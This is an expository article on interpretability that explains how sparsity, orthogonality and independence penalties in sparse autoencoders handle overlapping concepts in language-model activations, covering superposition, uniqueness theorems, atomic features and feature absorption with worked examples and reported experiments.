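# What sparsity and orthogonality penalties do to overlapping concepts

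## What do these methods assume when they look for separate concepts?

When a language model reads the word "Canada", each of its layers turns the word into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation*. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The model's later output can depend on Canada being a country, being in North America and starting with the letter C, so the activation must carry all of this at once, but none of its numbers is labeled. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, try to split the activation into *concepts*, which are properties of the input that a person could name.

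There are endless ways to split a list of numbers into parts, so a researcher has to prefer some over others. The popular methods favour splits in which few parts are active at a time, the parts point in very different directions, or the parts vary independently. Each preference is a *prior*, an assumption about the form of the answer that the researcher builds into the method through its loss, architecture or constraints. But real concepts overlap. Countries and continents turn up in the same sentences, and nearly every country name is a noun. A prior that favours separate parts may therefore recover what the network represents, or may give a tidy but incorrect account of it.

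### Directions and superposition

Most of this work starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its plainest form, every concept has a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength:

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of concept i, cᵢ is its value on this input, and m is the number of concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the activation for "Canada" as a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. For most other concepts, cᵢ is zero.

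*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, from the sentiment of film reviews to the state of an Othello board, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. In practice, people who use these methods assume something in between.

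A network also seems to need more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more concepts than dimensions, and named this *superposition*. It causes interference, in which the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. They trained small networks to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Interference does little harm in that case because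 the concepts are seldom present together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of the m concepts are present at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read every concept off the activation with a linear probe (a weighted sum of its entries). It also shows that the number of dimensions can't be much smaller. The number needed therefore grows slowly with the total number of concepts, but much faster with the number that can be present at once.

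### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If few concepts are present at a time, one can look for them by demanding few active parts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this. It is a small network, trained on the activations of a larger one, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. An encoder computes a code z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

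z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of W_dec is its *decoder direction*, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. (Much of the literature says "feature" for both the latent and the concept, which makes it awkward to ask whether the two agree.) The b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

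‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity term S with weight λ. Many implementations add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing altogether.

The quantity of interest is *L0*, the number of active latents, but a plain count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The common designs get round this in different ways:

- *L1* sets S to the sum of the latents' absolute activations, so the cost rises with how strongly latents fire as well as with how many do.
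- *TopK* needs no sparsity term. The encoder keeps the K largest entries for each input and zeroes the others.
- *BatchTopK* applies the same rule to a whole batch, keeping the b × K largest entries across b inputs. A crowded input can then use more than K latents and a plain one fewer.
- *JumpReLU* passes a value unchanged if it lies above a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise, with a sparsity term to control how many values get through.

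Someone still has to choose how sparse the code should be, either directly through K or indirectly through λ. The usual justification for sparsity, given in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that a corpus may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

The choice of σ adds a second assumption, about the shape of the region each concept occupies. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) points out that a latent with a plain threshold (JumpReLU, or the simpler ReLU, which zeroes negative values) fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK latent fires where its value is among the k largest, which suits concepts that each occupy their own wedge of the space. On synthetic clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly on a concept that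 no flat boundary could separate from the rest.

Two other penalties take one line each. An *orthogonality penalty* is a loss term that grows with the cosine similarity between pairs of directions. An *independence penalty* is a loss term that grows with the statistical dependence between coordinates of the code across the dataset. (Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, borrow the sparsity term.)

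### Four meanings of "separable"

People defend all of these penalties by saying that concepts are separable. The word covers at least four properties:

1. *Independent occurrence.* In the data, knowing that one concept is present gives no information about the other.
2. *Orthogonal directions.* The two concepts' directions in activation space are at right angles.
3. *Rare co-firing.* The latents for the two concepts are seldom active on the same input.
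4. *Separate control.* Someone can change one concept and leave the other as it was.

An independence penalty assumes the first, an orthogonality penalty assumes the second, and a sparsity penalty pushes towards the third. None of them targets the fourth, which is often what the user wants.

"Airplane" and "sky" can be changed separately even though they don't occur independently. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) discuss this pair in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, where they build a network layer that forces named concepts onto uncorrelated, orthogonal axes. They concede that full decorrelation may be too strong for concepts like these. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 300 show sky, 50 show an airplane and 45 show both. If the concepts occurred independently, we would expect only 15 to show both. A photo editor can still erase the airplane and keep the sky, or replace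 the sky with a hangar and keep the airplane.

Rare co-firing fails too, if the latents are right. A latent for "airplane" and a latent for "sky" ought to fire together on 45 of the 50 airplane photographs. One could abolish the co-firing by using the latents "airplane in the sky" and "sky without an airplane", which never fire together. But then no latent stands for sky. (A close relative of this failure is *absorption*, in which a general latent stays silent on some of its own cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.)

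Whether the directions are orthogonal depends on the network, not only on the photographs. Even correlated concepts can have orthogonal directions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that always appeared together tended to end up at right angles when there was room. With less room they ended up close together, and with less still they merged into a single direction. A network can also tell concepts apart without keeping them orthogonal. Chen and colleagues compared the activations of images showing different objects in a standard image classifier and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.74. The average was still about 0.74 after extra training to classify those objects, but their whitening layer reduced it to 0.05. Part of the 0.74 may reflect what all photographs have in common, because the comparison uses whole activations rather than concept directions.

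Concepts don't need orthogonal directions to be read out cleanly. For example, if "cat" and "happy", a pair that Garg and colleagues use, have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8. The probe (1, −4/3) still returns the value of "cat" exactly and ignores "happy", and the probe (0, 5/3) does the opposite. Each concept's probe only has to be at right angles to the other concept's direction. These probes are longer than the directions, so they amplify noise, but they don't mix the two concepts.

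Two models that make identical predictions can also have different angles between their concept directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that a language model's next-word probabilities depend only on products between context vectors and word vectors, so one can stretch the word vectors and apply the compensating change to the context vectors without changing the probabilities. They therefore choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can be controlled separately are orthogonal. Two concepts meet this condition if every combination of their values makes sense. English or French can go with male or female ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"), whereas English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot vary freely. They add that concepts which pass this test may still be correlated in real text. This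 links the fourth property to the second, but largely through the choice of measure. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence in any case because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 0.016.

### Four kinds of overlap

Airplanes and sky overlap by *correlation*, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict, though each can occur alone. A method that looks for one concept can easily pick up part of a correlated one. Park and colleagues note that if French text in a corpus were mostly about men, a probe for "French" could also pick up some "male". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in directions that researchers extract to steer a model's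 output. Negative correlation also counts, as with Harry Potter and French poetry, which seldom appear together.

*Implication* is stricter. Every mammal is an animal, so one of the four combinations, a mammal that is not an animal, cannot occur. A faithful "animal" latent therefore has to fire whenever "mammal" does. Separate control works in only one direction, since "mammal" can be changed to "bird" while keeping "animal", but "animal" cannot be removed while keeping "mammal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. proved a link between such hierarchies and the geometry of their representations, and tested it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the *difference* between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is nearly orthogonal to "animal", though the same warning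 about chance applies. If that is right, "mammal" is not orthogonal to "animal". When the difference is as long as the parent vector, the cosine between parent and child is about 0.71.

*Similarity of meaning* can occur without co-occurrence. A sentence is rarely in both Spanish and Portuguese, but the two languages share so much that one would expect their directions to be close. An orthogonality penalty would push these directions apart strongly, while a sparsity penalty would have little effect because the two concepts are rarely active together.

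Latitude, temperature and the shades between blue and green *vary continuously*. Such a range has no natural boundaries, so the number of "separate concepts" in it depends on where someone decides to divide it.

### Legibility and faithfulness

It is easy to confuse an explanation's *legibility*, which is how easily a person can read it, with its *faithfulness*, which is how closely it matches what the model represents and computes. The usual automated score, which Peng and colleagues describe, tests legibility. A researcher gives a language model texts on which a latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and the language model proposes the concept that the first group shares. The researcher then checks how well that label agrees with the latent's activity. The latent "airplane in the sky" would score very well, but the test does not measure whether the network has any such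 unit.

Faithfulness is harder to score because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a large language model. Researchers therefore test SAEs on toy data built from concepts they define themselves. They choose each concept's direction, how often it occurs and which concepts correlate, then add up the vectors, train an SAE on the sums, and compare its decoder directions with the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 learned the true directions. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE mixed correlated concepts together. Researchers usually compare SAEs of equal sparsity by reconstruction error, and this SAE had a lower error (2.73) than one built by hand from the true directions with the same L0 (4.88).

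Toy data of this kind is built to satisfy the linear hypothesis, and in this case its directions are also exactly orthogonal. These conditions are made to suit the method, so failure is strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because a real network may not meet those conditions.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on real language models with controlled text. A grammar generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and the researchers could set how strongly two of these correlated. By correlational measures the SAEs did well: most latents predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over several latents. But latents that looked separate by these measures did not give separate control when the researchers steered with them, which here meant forcing a latent to a high value.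 The team scored how far the target concept moved relative to all the unrelated ones together, so that a score of 1 means equal movement. With the concepts only weakly correlated, ReLU SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M averaged 0.29 and TopK SAEs 0.84. The scores may be low partly because the latent that best detects a concept in the input need not be the one that controls it in the output.

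## Why expect concepts to be separable at all?

Despite such mixed results, any method for finding concepts has to assume something about their form, because many different sets of concepts could have produced the same data. Defenders of sparsity, orthogonality and independence start from this need and argue that their assumptions are good ones.

### Why the data can't decide

The best-known proof comes from research on *disentangled representations*, codes in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered data generated by giving independent factors random values and then turning those values into an observation, such as an image, which is all the learner sees. They proved that with two or more continuous factors, infinitely many other codes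 also have independent coordinates and produce exactly the same distribution of observations, even though each of their coordinates depends on every factor.

Gaussian factors show why. Suppose a set of pictures shows discs whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

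Both new coordinates have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the two original variances, which is zero because those variances are equal, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. A decoder that rotates u back into z and then draws the disc produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. So the rotated code fits equally well, and an independence penalty is zero for both codes. But u₁ means something like "large and bright", and changing it alone changes both size and brightness.

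Factors without this rotational symmetry can also be mixed undetected. If size and brightness were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, rotating them would turn the square of possible values into a diamond, which a learner could notice. But one can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then map each coordinate back to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both size and brightness.

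Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without access to the true factors. They concluded that a learner needs assumptions about the model, which favour one solution, and assumptions about the data, which make that solution the right one.

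Sparsity can favor the correct code over a rotated one. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10% of inputs, independently. The correct code has 0.2 active latents on average. A code rotated by 45 degrees has two active latents whenever either concept is present, which happens on 19% of inputs, so its average is 0.38. SAEs also have a linear decoder, which rules out nonlinear stretching and squashing. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers have long known how to recover independent factors from linear mixtures if the factors aren't Gaussian, but have no comparable guarantee for nonlinear mixtures.

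### When a sparse code is the only one

Superposition brings back the ambiguity in another form. If a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce any given activation exactly. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that sparsity can single out one of them. Let μ be the dictionary's *coherence*, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. If an activation has a code with fewer than

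(1 + 1/μ)/2

active directions, every other code for that activation has more.

If there were two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions that equals zero. If w is the largest weight in that sum, the other directions must cancel the direction with weight w. Each contributes at most μw along that direction, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. The sum would then include at least 1 + 1/μ directions, which is a contradiction.

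Coherence can't be zero when directions outnumber dimensions. The *Welch bound* gives a floor for N directions in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used an SAE with 65,536 directions on the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. At this dictionary size, the floor is about 0.0205 and the uniqueness limit is about 24.9. So in the best conceivable dictionary, if a code has at most 24 active directions, no other code for the same activation is as sparse. They allowed up to 20 active directions. Adding more directions to the dictionary would hardly change the limit, because the floor never rises above 1/√d, which is 1/48 here.

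The guarantee shrinks quickly as coherence rises, and at a coherence of 0.5 it covers only one active direction. Three unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, show why. Here v₂ = v₁ + v₃, so v₁ + v₂ is the same activation as 2v₁ + v₃. Both codes have two active directions, so sparsity can't distinguish them.

Actual dictionaries have coherence far above the minimum. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of around 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness for only four active directions. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, found that the coherence of trained SAEs often exceeds even a looser level, √(20 ln N / d). For a dictionary of the size above, that level is 0.31, which would guarantee uniqueness for only two active directions. The theorem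 covers the worst case, and one very close pair can make its bound useless for the whole dictionary, so most codes may well be unique with far more active directions than it guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to want low coherence, but it can't certify that codes are unique in the SAEs people actually train.

The uniqueness condition also helps to justify the L1 penalty. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, in *SIAM Review*, describe finding the sparsest code as a search through all possible subsets of directions. There are about 6 × 10⁹¹ ways to choose 24 directions from 65,536. But whenever a code satisfies the condition, it also has the smallest sum of absolute values among all exact codes, and a computer can minimise that sum efficiently. Noise is another problem because a small disturbance can completely change which code is sparsest. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations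 in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) proves that recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure, such as low coherence.

### Independent mechanisms with correlated causes

Uniqueness is no use if the unique answer is the wrong one, so defenders also need a reason to think the world comes in separable parts. Many appeal to the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. It uses a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise:

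Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and the noise terms Nᵢ are independent of each other. The mechanism for Xᵢ is its conditional distribution given those causes. As Miller and colleagues state the principle, changing one mechanism does not affect the others or give any information about them.

This is a claim about mechanisms, and it allows any amount of correlation between the causes that feed into them. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 200 smoke, 200 drink heavily and 100 do both. If the habits were independent, we would expect only 40 to do both. Smoke damages the lungs and alcohol damages the liver, so lung and liver disease will be correlated too. But the two mechanisms are still independent, because a drug that protects the liver from alcohol doesn't change what smoke does to the lungs. So the principle supports looking for parts that someone can change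 separately, but not penalizing statistical dependence. The correct code here has one coordinate for smoking and one for drinking, and that penalty would be high for it because the habits are correlated.

Getting from this principle to orthogonal directions takes another step. In the model that Miller and colleagues use, an activation is a sum of concept directions, and the network reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. Raising one concept by δ changes the reading for another by δ times the cosine between their directions, so the other reading stays the same only if the two directions are orthogonal.

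A network could use better probes, like the ones that separated "cat" from "happy" in the earlier example. But when the directions greatly outnumber the dimensions, the other directions usually span the whole space, so no probe can be at right angles to all of them. Some leakage is therefore unavoidable. Low coherence helps keep it small, which is why Miller and colleagues add an orthogonality penalty to their SAE.

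### Orthogonal under which measure?

Park and colleagues get from separate control to orthogonality in a different way, through their choice of a measure of angle. They call concepts that can vary separately, such as gender and language, *causally separable*, and the measure that makes them orthogonal a *causal inner product*. Their poster gives a way to estimate it:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where γ and γ′ are directions in the space of word vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of those vectors.

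Suppose the male–female direction is (1, 0) and the English–French direction is (0.8, 0.6), so their ordinary cosine is 0.8. If the two concepts each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the covariance matrix has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and the formula gives an inner product of zero. If their correlation were ρ instead, their cosine under this inner product would be −ρ. The estimate therefore depends on the concepts being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This is a milder condition than independence in running text, because each word counts once, however common it is.

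Researchers call three things the "representation" of a concept: the difference between word pairs such as "king" and "queen", the probe that detects the concept, and the vector that steers the model towards it. The paper's main contribution, according to Lee and colleagues, is showing that these are the same object. They also report that directions such as male–female, English–French and country–capital were orthogonal to each other when the concepts were causally separable.

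That last result is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. This is not too surprising, because multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the word vectors, and evenly spread vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero values of this inner product as a sign of approximate separability. That inference needs a comparison with pairs of concepts known not to be separable.

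An orthogonality penalty in an SAE normally uses the ordinary cosine, so Park and colleagues' argument supports it only if that cosine agrees with the causal one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them, ordinary angles have no fixed meaning. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this point from the last layer to the hidden ones.

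### A theory of atomic features

The uniqueness theorem for sparse codes takes the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE has to learn it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) addresses this harder problem. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K of these directions nearly cancels out. The concepts behind the directions are called *atomic features*, or atoms. The paper proves that if every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces all the activations, and none does so with shorter codes. Under the same condition, any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K directions on some inputs.

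They give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes a second invented word, "nosidewalk", and the phrase "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The person now has two words, the same number as with "tree" and "sidewalk", but needs longer descriptions. So sparsity itself can favour the parts over the combination, provided the parts sometimes occur apart.

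A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If the sparsity is right, a near-optimal small dictionary recovers the most common atoms, and larger ones recover more. For any two atoms, each must sometimes appear without the other, because no method could separate two atoms that always occur together. Implication breaks this condition, since "mammal" never appears without "animal", so another version of the theorem covers hierarchies. It determines when the parent and child latents should fire, but not the child's direction. Subtracting any positive multiple of the parent's direction from the child's, and raising the parent's activation to compensate, changes neither the sum nor which latents are active. The angle between "mammal" and "animal" in a learned dictionary is therefore partly arbitrary.

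They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. The theory predicts that latents in small SAEs persist in larger ones. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. For comparison, 87% had a match when the Gemini SAE was retrained at the same size with a new random seed. However, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which reseeded SAEs shared as few as 30%.

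SAEs trained on different text should also learn similar directions for whatever is common in both. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. This difference helps rule out similar training data as the only explanation, since that would have helped both methods.

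For hierarchies, the prediction is that a large enough SAE recovers parent and child concepts together. On word prefixes, geography and biological species, average recovery at every level peaked at one of the two largest sizes. The latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of "ab" words in the smallest SAE, 24% at 2,048 latents, and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so they suspect that too much sparsity caused it.

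*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, the ICML version, adds that SAEs trained on different embedding models should share latents. The two largest SAEs had about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 at 0.5 or more. That is 8% and 21% of their latents, far more than expected by chance but well short of a fully shared set.

These results are good evidence that SAEs find something stable, and against the view that latents simply split as dictionaries grow. They are weaker evidence that the stable things are atoms. An even mixture of two orthogonal atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would pass as a match for either. All the SAEs also share the same sparsity assumption, so any errors it causes could appear in all of them. Matching by activation instead of direction gives similar persistence, 60% for Gemini and 66%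 for Nemotron, which helps with the concern about mixtures but not the one about the shared assumption.

Hu and colleagues have a separate theory of atoms, which requires them by definition to be nearly orthogonal under an inner product of the researchers' own. On three language models, they found sparse, nearly orthogonal dictionaries that reproduce 99.9% of the variance in the activations and score 99.8% on their own measure of whether atoms and combinations of atoms can be told apart. But because the definition requires separability, this fit can't show that the models lack concepts that don't meet the definition.

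### Concepts that fall outside the arguments

Some useful concepts aren't sparse. In a mostly English corpus, a latent for "this text is in English" might be active on 95% of inputs. An SAE can avoid most of the resulting sparsity penalty by adding the English direction to its constant offset and using a latent for "not in English" that subtracts it. The reconstruction is the same, and the new latent is active on only 5% of inputs. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one way of describing the distinction, but the uniqueness theorems don't show that the network represents it that way.

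The arguments also do not imply that useful concepts are independent in the data or orthogonal in the ordinary sense. For example, smoking and heavy drinking are not independent, and "mammal" and "animal" need not be orthogonal.

Even a complete list of atoms might not be a list of concepts. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a network could compute entirely with sparse directions in superposition while many of those directions have no meaning that people can interpret. A concept people care about, such as whether a statement is honest, could then be spread over hundreds of atoms, and an SAE that recovered every atom correctly would still have no latent for it.

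## What does a sparsity penalty do to concepts that occur together?

The uniqueness results for atomic features require that concepts sometimes occur apart, but "short" never occurs without "starts with S". For pairs like this, the same activation can be written in a second way that uses fewer active latents and so has a lower sparsity penalty.

### How absorption lowers the loss

In a simple example, a parent concept p and a child concept c have orthogonal directions of length 1. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and the child is present on 5%, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1 whenever they are present. So 20% of inputs contain p alone and 5% contain p + c.

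The true dictionary has one latent for each concept. In an alternative dictionary, the child's decoder direction is p + c, rescaled to length 1, and the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. The vector p + c has length √2, so the child latent alone reproduces it exactly with an activation of √2.

| Dictionary | Activations on p alone (20%) | Activations on p + c (5%) | Expected L1 | Expected L0 |
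|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing | 1 | √2 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so any positive weight on sparsity favors the second. The encoder can easily compute the second dictionary's latents. If the parent latent is the dot product of the activation with p − c, it equals 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is also present.

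*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and proved that training can produce it gradually. In the proof, the child's decoder direction is c + δp, and the parent latent's activation falls to 1 − δ when both concepts are present. The two contributions still add up to p + c for every δ between 0 and 1, while the expected L1 is 0.30 − 0.05δ, which falls to 0.25 at δ = 1. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, but if all decoder directions are held at length 1, the expected L1 still falls continuously as δ increases, to 0.271.

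They then trained SAEs with four latents on four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions, using the probabilities above. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the child occurred only with the parent, the SAE learned the absorbing dictionary for that pair but still recovered the two unrelated concepts. Absorption doesn't happen in the independent case because the child sometimes appears without the parent. On those inputs, an SAE whose child latent points at p + c would have to subtract the parent, which it can't do because latents can't have negative activations.

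Absorption can happen even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In a variant where the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its appearances, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent was alone but only 0.67 when the child was also present. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. It also appeared when they let the parent's strength vary. With both concepts at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's only 0.22. These numbers are consistent with a merged child latent that supplies about 0.78 of the parent, while the parent latent adds the rest. At a parent strength of 0.75, there was nothing left to add, and the parent latent did not activate.

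Absorption can occur without an L1 term too. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with K = 2 on twelve concepts, including a parent present on 40% of inputs and a child present on 60% of those. An average of 2.14 concepts are present per input, slightly over the budget of 2. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the budget, and the SAE did learn to absorb. This result doesn't show what would happen with a generous budget.

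### First-letter tests on language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a spelling task, where the right answer is always known. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" after a few solved examples, and recorded its activations at the word "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, then used the rest to compare the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model.

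No SAE had letter latents as accurate as the probes. Latents in the sparser SAEs tended to miss many words, though they were usually right when active. Those in the less sparse SAEs tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often when active.

One SAE on layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to detect "starts with S" cleanly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent that responds to variants of "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

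Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Doing so had no significant effect after the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the model had been getting the letter from the "short" latent.

Their absorption rate generalizes this case:

1. Find the latent, or small set of latents, that best detects a letter. An extra latent joins the set if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that separate latents for "L" and "l" don't count as absorption.
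2. Collect the words that the probe gets right but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much each active latent matters to the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1.0 (in the model's score for the right letter relative to the others) and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the count by the number of words the probe gets right.

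All of the hundreds of SAEs tested showed some absorption, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Absorption also appeared in SAEs the team trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspection, but report that a wide range of values gives similar results. The measure probably undercounts, since it ignores partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

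*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a simpler definition that doesn't require testing the model's behavior. Under this definition, absorption occurs whenever the parent latent is inactive on at least some of the child's cases. In the worked example above, it is inactive on all of them.

Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size and sparsity won't solve absorption. In word-prefix tests, however, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg removed the dip they found by allowing more active latents. Doing so may therefore prevent some absorption, although in Gemma Scope it also made the letter latents less precise.

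### What the user loses

In the worked example, the parent concept is always present when the parent latent is active, but the latent is inactive in 20% of the parent's cases. With five such children that never overlap, it would be inactive in all of them.

Labeling a latent from the texts that activate it most can't reveal the gap, because all those texts would contain words that start with S. More data won't average the gap out either, because a latent that fails to activate on "short" once will probably fail on it nearly every time.

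Words that start with S are easy to find without an SAE, but Chanin and colleagues point out that people want to use latents to track things like bias and deceptive behavior. A latent for deception could pass every inspection and still fail to activate on one common type of deception that has its own latent. It also becomes harder to find all the latents behind a behavior, because a concept like "starts with S" may be spread over its main latent and many latents for individual words.

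Editing also becomes less reliable. The same team tried to change the letter that the model reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if other latents carry the letter for some words.

The information is still there. Someone with a probe for "starts with S" can add up what all the active latents contribute along the probe's direction and get the right answer for "short". But training the probe takes labeled examples of the concept, and SAEs are appealing in large part because they find concepts nobody has labeled.

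Several newer designs try to prevent absorption during training, including Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside large ones, and OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in directly. Earlier methods identified parent-child pairs by checking that the child latent is active only when the parent latent is. An absorbed pair fails that check because the parent latent is inactive when the child latent is active. *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how parent and child latents reconstruct the activation, and reports finding far more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs.

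### When the specific latents disappear

The penalty can also remove the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, where each child's direction is a shared "fruit" direction v plus its own part αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ are orthogonal and have length 1. If k children are present together and each active latent costs λ, there are two simple options. One latent per child costs λk and reconstructs everything. A single "fruit" latent costs λ, but loses the children's own parts, which adds an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

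λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1.0 for two children and 0.625 for five. For one child there is no threshold, because a "fruit" latent saves nothing. (The paper calls this absorption too, although here the general latent survives and the specific ones vanish.)

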